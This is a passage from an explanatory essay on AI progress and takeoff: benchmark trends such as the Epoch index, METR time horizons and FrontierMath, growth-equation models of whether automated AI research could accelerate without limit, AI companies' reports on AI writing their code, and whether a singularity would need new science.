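|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 100% | 100% |

When only whole answers are scored, arithmetic seems to barely improve between A and C and then emerge. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one that gave credit only for an exactly correct answer and one that gave credit only for choosing the right option from a list. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the performance curves became much smoother.

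However, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. An accountant cannot use a total with one wrong digit, and a program with one serious error may not run. In such cases usefulness does rise suddenly, and the finer score is valuable mainly as a warning. Later work also suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities appeared only once a model's errors in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules.

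Most of these charts plot scores against the size of the model or the computing used to train it. A steep rise on such a chart could take a week or several years, depending on how quickly developers build larger models.

### The first reasoning models

A single test is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

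$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the test and $a$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If $a$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one that is a unit better scores 73%, and one two units better scores 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

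The clearest candidate for a jump came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. These models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and OpenAI had trained them with rewards for reaching correct answers. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's figures, the record score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or 3.3 points a year, and then to 135.9 that September. At the earlier rate, the last 5.9 points would have taken nearly 1.8 years instead of 12 weeks, so they came about 1.6 years early.

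In a later table from Epoch AI, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2 and o1-mini scores 136.6, which raises the lead to 2.0 years. But the lead falls to about seven months if the earlier growth was about 8 points a year, the rate Epoch found when it extended the index back to December 2021. Epoch warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. On any of these figures, the new models were far less than ten years early.

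### Faster growth since 2024

Faster growth since September 2024 has mattered more than the step that month. According to the same later table, the record held by reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for other models. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record, at 162.5. The old trend from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have reached only 135.9 by then, and would have taken almost nine more years to reach 162.5. The step accounts for about 6 of the 27 extra points, and faster growth for the rest.

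Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. This avoids choosing a curve after the fact.

On three of the four measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study cannot establish whether growth changed once in 2024 or is still speeding up. The fourth measure used a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but its record before reasoning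 models covered only about a year.

The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. Progress may have been slower in other kinds of work. The measures also cover many of the same models and similar tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

The points on the index depend on choices in the statistical model, so 10 points near the bottom need not mean the same gain in ability as 10 near the top. In November 2026 Epoch changed its method to estimate uncertainty better. Charts from around this time by the organisation Globaia give 122 for GPT-4 and 174 for the current record. If that lower score for GPT-4 is right and the other two scores stay the same, o1-mini's lead shrinks from 2.0 years to about ten months.

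A high score on the index also does not guarantee good work. The same month, Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index.

### Tests that fell within months

Results on single tests look much more sudden. FrontierMath, which Epoch runs, is a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

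The two scores are not strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. A correct solution gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections probably raised the scores somewhat, but they can't explain most of the rise.

The formula behind the index explains much of this rise. If the problems are about equally hard and $a$ is 1, going from 5% to 97.6% takes a gain of 6.6 units of ability. If ability rose by that amount at a steady rate over 14 months, the score would still go from 10% to 90% in about nine months. The index did rise steadily over most of this period, from 150 to 162.5 in the first ten months after GPT-5. The test covers only a narrow range of difficulty, and the models passed through it quickly.

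Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose even faster. The test consists of simple computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

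These results used the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used memory features that OpenAI had designed. Comparing the 0.50% with the 99.9% would therefore mix progress in models with a change in harness.

Even this rise contains only a small discontinuity by the AI Impacts method. Scores rose by about 30 points in the four months to July and by another 32 in the next six weeks. At the earlier rate, the second gain would have taken a little over four months, so Astra's score came about three months early. The calculation is of little use for the first scores, because a new test has no earlier trend to compare them with.

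### METR's time horizons

The research group METR uses a measure with no fixed maximum. It times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in programming, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
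| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the later rows are only roughly comparable. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from three months to a little over four. The horizon more than doubled in the ten weeks between the last two models in the table, which puts Claude Opus 4.6 a few months ahead of even the faster trend.

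A long horizon does not require a large change in the model. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a model may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If that chance is a small number $\varepsilon$, the horizon in minutes is approximately

$$T_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

A model with a 1% chance of failing in each minute has a horizon of 69 minutes, and one with a 0.1% chance has a horizon of eleven and a half hours. If the failure rate fell in a straight line towards zero, the horizon would grow as a hyperbola, so it could rise sharply even though the failure rate was changing steadily.

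The measure has a practical ceiling, because METR needs harder tasks to test more capable models. In spring 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and said values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If another model had a horizon of 200 hours, METR could tell it was above the ceiling but not by how much. A jump would therefore be hardest to measure among the most capable models, the ones that matter most for takeoff. To raise the ceiling, METR would need people to spend weeks on each new task.

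### Whether ten years is the right bar

AI Impacts chose its threshold of ten years of progress for a collection that included pyramids and sailing ships. In AI, a jump that large would be enormous. At 14 points a year, a single release would have to raise the Epoch index by 140 points to qualify. A small chatbot from April 2023 scored 54, only 108 points below Claude Fable 5. On METR's measure, ten years of doubling every four months would multiply the time horizon by about a billion.

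If a jump is an advance that came at least a year early, AI has had several. AlexNet was about three years early, AlphaGo probably a few years, and the first reasoning models between seven months and two years. Each followed a new method, much as Krauss would expect, but this list, like his, leaves out new methods that didn't lead to advances.

The right threshold for a jump depends on the question. A government that needs two years to pass a law should care about a jump of one year, and so should a company deciding how to test its next model. Yudkowsky expected decades of progress within weeks, far faster than anything in the record of AI, so ten years is a reasonable threshold for his dispute with Hanson.

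Hanson doubted that one team could outrun the world, so another measure is the best project's lead over its rivals. By Globaia's count, the record on the Epoch index has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, a level OpenAI had passed about four months earlier, in early March. That gap is small compared with the lead Yudkowsky had in mind, but it would matter much more if progress became several times faster.

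This record fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, but it is weak evidence against a later jump. Yudkowsky expected the decisive change only once an AI crossed some threshold, and said that smooth progress before then would not contradict him. Christiano complained that this view rules out almost nothing in advance. When he wrote up their olympiad bet, he noted that they had also looked for a prediction he could make that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely to come true. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world.

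## When automated research would speed itself up without limit

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to speed up AI research eventually. Whether that research would keep accelerating depends on how many extra researchers each improvement adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Hanson raised the second factor in 1998 but had little data on it. Economists have since measured it in several industries.

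### Research productivity

Research productivity is the rate of improvement obtained per unit of research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it by treating growth as a product:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

The number of researchers is estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. A company that spends $20 million on research when such a worker earns $100,000 a year counts as having 200 researchers, even if some of the money was spent on equipment. Dividing by the wage keeps pay rises from being counted as extra research.

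The paper's best-known example is Moore's law. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, or about 35% growth a year. To keep up that rate, the industry eventually needed more than 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its old level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a report on an earlier version of the paper, gives the decline as 6.8% a year. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), research on crops and medicine also produces less for the money than it used to.

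For the whole American economy, the growth rate in the formula is that of productivity, the output the country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) notes that the number of researchers grows by multiples, while productivity growth rises and falls only slightly. There were about 23 times as many researchers in the early twenty-first century as in the 1930s, but productivity was growing more slowly, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41.

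These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Measured instead by the number of components each researcher added to a chip per year, research productivity rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, as the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times. Bloom and his colleagues used percentages because they were testing a common assumption in theories of economic growth, that a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed percentage of growth.

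### The growth equation

Charles Jones, one of the four authors, had proposed an equation in 1995 that allows ideas to become harder to find:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $dA/dt$ is how fast it improves, $L$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\varphi$ describes how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if earlier results make later ones easier, and negative if researchers have already used up the easy ideas. Whenever $\varphi$ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage each year, which is what Bloom and his colleagues found.

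AI changes the equation because $L$ no longer has to be a number of people. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research, $L$ therefore grows in proportion to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda+\varphi}$$

This is the feedback equation that Sandberg discussed, with $\lambda+\varphi$ as the strength of the feedback. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\,1-\lambda-\varphi}$ times as long as the one before, so when $\lambda+\varphi$ exceeds 1, the doublings get shorter and the result is runaway hyperbolic growth.

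The table compares three cases in which $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | AI researchers, φ = 0.2 | AI researchers, φ = −0.25 | Fixed number of people, φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.19 times | 1.74 times |
| Time for 5 doublings | 3.9 years | 7.3 years | 20 years |
| Time for 10 doublings | 5.8 years | 25 years | 344 years |
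| Time for 20 doublings | 7.2 years | 164 years | about 88,000 years |
| Time for all doublings | 7.7 years | no finite time | no finite time |

When $\varphi$ is 0.2, AI researchers can double the level of technology infinitely many times in about 7.7 times as long as the first doubling takes. When $\varphi$ is −0.25, technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Yet the two cases reach their fifth doubling, when technology is 32 times better, less than three and a half years apart. Anyone watching the early doublings would need good measurements to tell which case they were in.

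### Jumps and runaway growth

The table's runaway case contains no discontinuity, since each doubling is only 13% shorter than the last. A discontinuity also doesn't necessarily start runaway growth. Suppose that in the case where $\varphi$ is −0.25, someone invents a device that improves the technology about a thousandfold overnight. That is ten doublings, which would otherwise have taken 25 years. The next doubling still takes 5.7 years and the one after that 6.7, just as they would have if the technology had reached the same level gradually.

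An invention can change the path if it changes how research works. Replacing a fixed number of people with AI researchers, for example, moves the technology from the table's last column to one of the others. The replacement could happen gradually, as AI takes over one research task after another, with no jump in any measure of performance.

### Whether past research was above the threshold

Economists often combine the two exponents into one number, the returns to research effort:

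$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}$$

If $\varphi$ is below 1, $r$ exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda+\varphi$ exceeds 1. In the table, $r$ is 1.25 in the runaway case and 0.8 in the slowing one. If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

For chips, that gives 35% divided by a little under 7%, or about 5. Ideas for better chips were getting harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to prevent runaway growth if better chips had supplied all the research effort. Engineers did use each generation of chips to design the next, as Damien Sullivan pointed out in 1998, but people still did most of the thinking. Bloom and his colleagues also counted spending on equipment as research effort, so adding AI researchers without adding equipment would achieve less than this figure suggests.

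For the whole economy, the estimates imply that $r$ is only about a third. If AI researchers multiplied no faster than the general level of technology improved, growth would slow even if they did all the research. Whether automated research would speed itself up can therefore differ between technologies, and AI software needs its own estimate of $r$.

### Estimates for AI software

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that AI could set off runaway software progress without additional chips. They concluded from the history of AI algorithms that new researchers might improve the software quickly enough to overcome diminishing returns.

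Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then built a simulation. It starts with a speed-up when AI takes over the research, and it includes the drawbacks of having many researchers work at once, the distance to the limits of software, and an estimate of $r$. They put the probability that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the probability that it would compress more than ten years into less than one at about 20%. These probabilities depend on ranges that they chose partly by judgement.

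*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed the evidence. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their argument.

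Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. For three areas of AI research, the central estimates of $r$ lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. One interval starts at 1.07. The other two start below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38, so those two areas could plausibly be in either of the table's cases with AI researchers.

The paper works out what the central estimates would mean. On average, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\varphi$ is −0.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace for the efficiency of training, nine doublings take

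$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1. With the same $r$ but a $\lambda$ of 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, because large numbers of researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, it would take about six years. So $r$ determines whether growth runs away, but not how quickly. The calculation starts from today's pace, so all of these periods would be shorter if automation gave an immediate speed-up, as Davidson and Houlden assume.

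The estimates of $r$ may be too high. Developers improved their algorithms while using far more computing power every year, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones. Some of the progress credited to better ideas may therefore have depended on having more chips. Ho and Whitfill also estimated the number of researchers in a field by counting the people who published papers in it, and that count may be too high or too low. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise $r$.

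### The computing bottleneck

Automated researchers would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the paper's range is 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

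Automated researchers would still need computers for their experiments, and would themselves run on some of the same chips. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and most of the rest went to experiments. If every useful idea needs a large experiment, a company with a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips would mostly have more experiments waiting to run.

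How serious this is depends on how easily researchers can replace computing with thought, for example by planning fewer and better experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing at AI companies. Their results were inconclusive. They could not rule out a software explosion if small experiments remain useful, but the available data suggest it is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

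Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. But better algorithms also make the largest training runs more powerful. If a useful experiment has to be a hundredth of the size of the largest run, the number of experiments that fit on the same chips doesn't change.

A better reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. They already predict the performance of large models by training small ones and extending the trend, and AI might become much better at this. It would help less with ideas that work only in large models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

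$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $C$ is the capability of a model, $A$ the quality of its algorithms, and $T$ the computing used to train it. If $T$ stays at 10, better algorithms raise $C$ only until $A$ reaches 10 and $C$ reaches 100.

Companies can also buy more chips. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the computing to make it more capable still. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that even if software progress stalled, AI could speed up progress by designing better chips and eventually automating the whole process of making them. They expect these loops to start more gradually than software loops, because building a factory takes longer than changing a program.

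### How short a generation can be

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers finish one model before using it to build the next. Toby Ord calls the time from one model to the next the "generation time", and shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that it matters more than the size of each improvement in determining whether growth can head towards infinity at a finite date.

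Suppose that capability starts at 1 and that its rate of improvement per generation equals its square. If improvement is continuous, capability reaches infinity after the length of one generation. If developers add the improvement only at the end of each generation, capability goes

$$1,\; 2,\; 6,\; 42,\; 1{,}806,\; 3{,}263{,}442,\; \dots$$

With three-month generations, it passes three million after 15 months. This is much faster than exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite. It could become infinite by a finite date only if developers completed infinitely many generations before then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If it did, even a gain of one unit per generation would be enough.

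Ord thinks the generation time will almost certainly hit some minimum, so he treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal case for an intelligence explosion. The standard equation with a fixed exponent can't produce such growth. Ray Kurzweil had also preferred this kind of growth, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He thought progress might follow $dA/dt = kA\log A$, which speeds up for ever without reaching infinity at a finite date.

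The minimum generation time matters for the forecasts, even if the difference between three million and infinity may not matter much for society. On Chan and colleagues' calculated schedule, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days, but training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more. To stay on schedule, developers would need to achieve several doublings in each generation or keep improving a model after its main training, and nobody knows how far either approach could go.

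### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and the table gives some of them. Nobody outside the companies has fully checked the figures.

| Measure | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by Claude | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
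| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding | 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier | OpenAI |

The scale behind the 26% figure, developed by Epoch AI, runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, but none was at level 5.

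Anthropic rated the work by examining internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a change in how the models judge the records could look like a change in the work.

None of these figures measures speed. Anthropic says it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is also self-reported, but it fits the outside evidence. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, even as Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. AI could still be helping a great deal if research is becoming harder at the same time, as happened with chip design.

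Amdahl's law explains part of the gap between code and progress. If AI makes a fraction $s$ of the work $m$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/m}$$

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI does that 80% instantly, the project goes only five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude wrote code faster than people at Anthropic could review it, so reviewing held up the work.

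Surveys of staff are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up work. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while staff at Anthropic reported about fourfold gains from Claude Mythos Preview. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The AI tools in that experiment are now far out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

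The same problem affects claims that AI is *not* speeding up research much. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

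### How close the feedback is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating with no increase in staff or computing. They multiplied three quantities, and the answer is yes if the product exceeds 1:

1. the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort
2. the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index
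3. the points gained on the index for each proportional improvement in algorithms

They estimate the first at 1, because algorithms and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year, and the third at 6.5, based on how the index rises with the computing used for training. For research to speed itself up without limit, the second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released within a few months of each other.

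To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period and took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported as the benefit at the end. This works out at

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9% per point. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

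The conclusion is fairly safe for the past two years. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and with the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, the estimate would be only about 4% per point. But the threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 8%, just below the 9% estimate, if research on algorithms had an $r$ of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

An average also doesn't show the trend. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight had added 15%, the average would be 9%, but the feedback would already have reached the threshold. Companies could narrow this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI.

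### Spurts that stall

Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of AI research than others, and show how this could produce a short burst of growth. Suppose that training a model takes two steps, each needing the same amount of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing needed for that step to nothing, the total only halves. Progress would be fast for a while and then stop, unless AI also learned to improve the other step.

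Some parts of the work can also only be improved so much. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI is likely to help first with problems like this, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster. Checking whether a new neural network design will work well at full size is much harder. An outsider who saw only the early burst of progress might mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

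### Forecasts of an explosion

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They also project that if the recent trend in METR's time horizons continues, AI would be able to complete research projects that take people months by mid-2028. This extrapolation is tentative and goes far beyond METR's current tasks, which take people at most 16 hours.

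Other forecasts vary widely. In a small study METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median probability of 20% that the growth of effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with a strong record gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

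These forecasts concern different events. Clark's forecast could come true without an explosion, because even if an AI builds its successor, each generation might be harder to improve than the last. Growth in effective computing could also triple while people still do part of the research, if AI speeds them up enough.

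## Whether a singularity needs new science or only new capability

An AI that could build its own successor would need to know a lot about making AI, but it might not need new knowledge of chemistry, biology or physics. Whether it could bring about a singularity without such knowledge depends on what else a singularity requires. Researchers have described three scenarios, which require very different amounts of discovery.

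### Three scenarios and what each must discover

In the software scenario, the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues examined, AI systems find better AI software through trial and error and by training larger models. This requires discovering which algorithms and training methods work, but not why they work.

In the factory scenario, robots use known technology to build more factories and more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this an industrial explosion. Until now factories have needed workers, so owners who kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to run them. If AI and robots could do nearly all skilled work, this limit would disappear. An industrial base that doubled every year would be about a thousand times as large after ten years, even if nobody invented anything new.

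MacAskill and Moorhouse think the two main obstacles are controlling the robots and making them cheaply. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect better AI to solve the problem of control, and they expect mass production to lower the cost, as it did for solar panels. Since 1976, installed solar capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold and the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold, which is a fall of about 27% per doubling of capacity.

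In the compressed century, technology advances as far in ten years as it otherwise would in a hundred. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The first Moon landing then comes less than four years after the first non-stop flight across the Pacific, and the first atomic test about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The same century produced the structure of DNA and the theory of computation, so this scenario requires much new science. They think such a scenario is more likely than not once AI can match human researchers.

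### Which scenarios would be a singularity

The table compares the scenarios with the four main definitions of a singularity.

| | Better AI software | Factories and robots | A century in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | If it spreads to the economy | Yes | Yes |
| Self-improving technology | If better AI speeds up AI research | Only if each doubling is faster than the last | Only if the new technology speeds up research |
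| Intelligence explosion | If each generation speeds up the next | No | Not necessarily |
| Prediction horizon | If AI goes far beyond human ability | Doubtful | Probably |
| New science needed | Perhaps none | Little or none | A great deal |

An economy that doubled every year would grow more than thirty times as fast as today's, and most people living through it would probably call it a singularity. But it would have no superhuman designers, and a forecaster could predict its main products because they already exist.

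The compressed century does not require an intelligence explosion either. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI software never starts to improve itself in a self-sustaining loop, but more computing power and ordinary advances in algorithms still produce over three hundred years' worth of technological progress in a decade. That figure does not account for delays from slow experiments.

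### The case that capability is enough

AI has already improved a great deal without the theory of the mind that Allen and Greaves thought it needed, and it could improve much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that people learn 100,000 times more efficiently than language models, based on the computation a brain performs by adulthood. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency. Chan and colleagues calculated that nine doublings would be enough to make software progress ten times as fast.

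Industry has room to grow too. Sunlight reaching the ground carries roughly 4,000 times the power people now use, so energy use could double about 12 times before reaching that limit. Solar panels, electric motors and machine tools rely on known physics. Drexler argued that engineers can design such devices in advance, and AI could do much of this work quickly.

### The case that progress stalls

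The human brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but knowing this isn't enough to build a machine that learns as well. Trial and error may close part of the gap and then stop working until somebody develops a theory of learning. In that case, Allen and Greaves would have identified the right obstacle and misjudged only how soon AI would meet it.

Hardware may also need new knowledge. Some layers in today's transistors are only a few atoms thick and can't become much thinner, so further progress will increasingly depend on new materials and designs. In medicine, nobody can design a cure for Alzheimer's disease from known biology, because biologists still disagree about what causes it.

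Another worry is that AI will fill in more detail within existing theories when a field needs a different theory. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* compares this to the map of the London Underground. Until 1933 the map placed stations at their true positions, which made central London unreadable. Adding detail would have made it worse. Passengers needed a clearer diagram, even if it was less geographically accurate. Kuhn would have called a change like this in science a revolution, and a system trained to extend the old map would have been unlikely to produce the new one.

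How much a stall matters depends on when it comes. If industry stopped growing after 12 doublings, its growth would have followed an S-curve, but industry would be about 4,000 times as large as before. If robots never became dextrous enough to build other robots, this growth would not start.

### The experiment limit

Much of science consists of waiting for something physical to happen, such as cells dividing, patients responding to a drug, or builders digging a tunnel for an accelerator. Amdahl's law therefore limits the benefit of faster thinking, as it does with faster coding. If a fifth of a project's time goes to physical work that nobody can speed up, even instant thinking makes the project only five times as fast.

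Sometimes people can speed up the physical work as well. If it takes a share $p$ of the time and becomes $k$ times as fast, while thinking becomes $m$ times as fast, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{p/k + (1-p)/m}$$

The table applies the formula to a project in which physical work takes a fifth of the time.

| Speed of thinking | Physical work unchanged | Physical work twice as fast | Physical work ten times as fast |
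|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 9.9 | 48 |
| Instant | 5 | 10 | 50 |

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. Even with instant thinking, this project would reach that speed only if physical work became twice as fast. Beyond a certain point, faster physical work helps much more than faster thinking.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year, or roughly fiftyfold in a century. To fit a century of progress into a decade, effort has to rise by a factor of about 600, because the same accumulated work has to happen in a tenth of the time. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which brings the requirement to 10,000. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort rises ten-millionfold over the decade, or at least ten-billionfold in another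 passage. Both figures are far above the requirement.

The factor of ten is a guess, and it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If physical work takes a fixed fifth of the time, extra thinking can't replace it, and even a margin of a thousand or a million makes no difference. The dispute therefore depends on whether that fifth is fixed.

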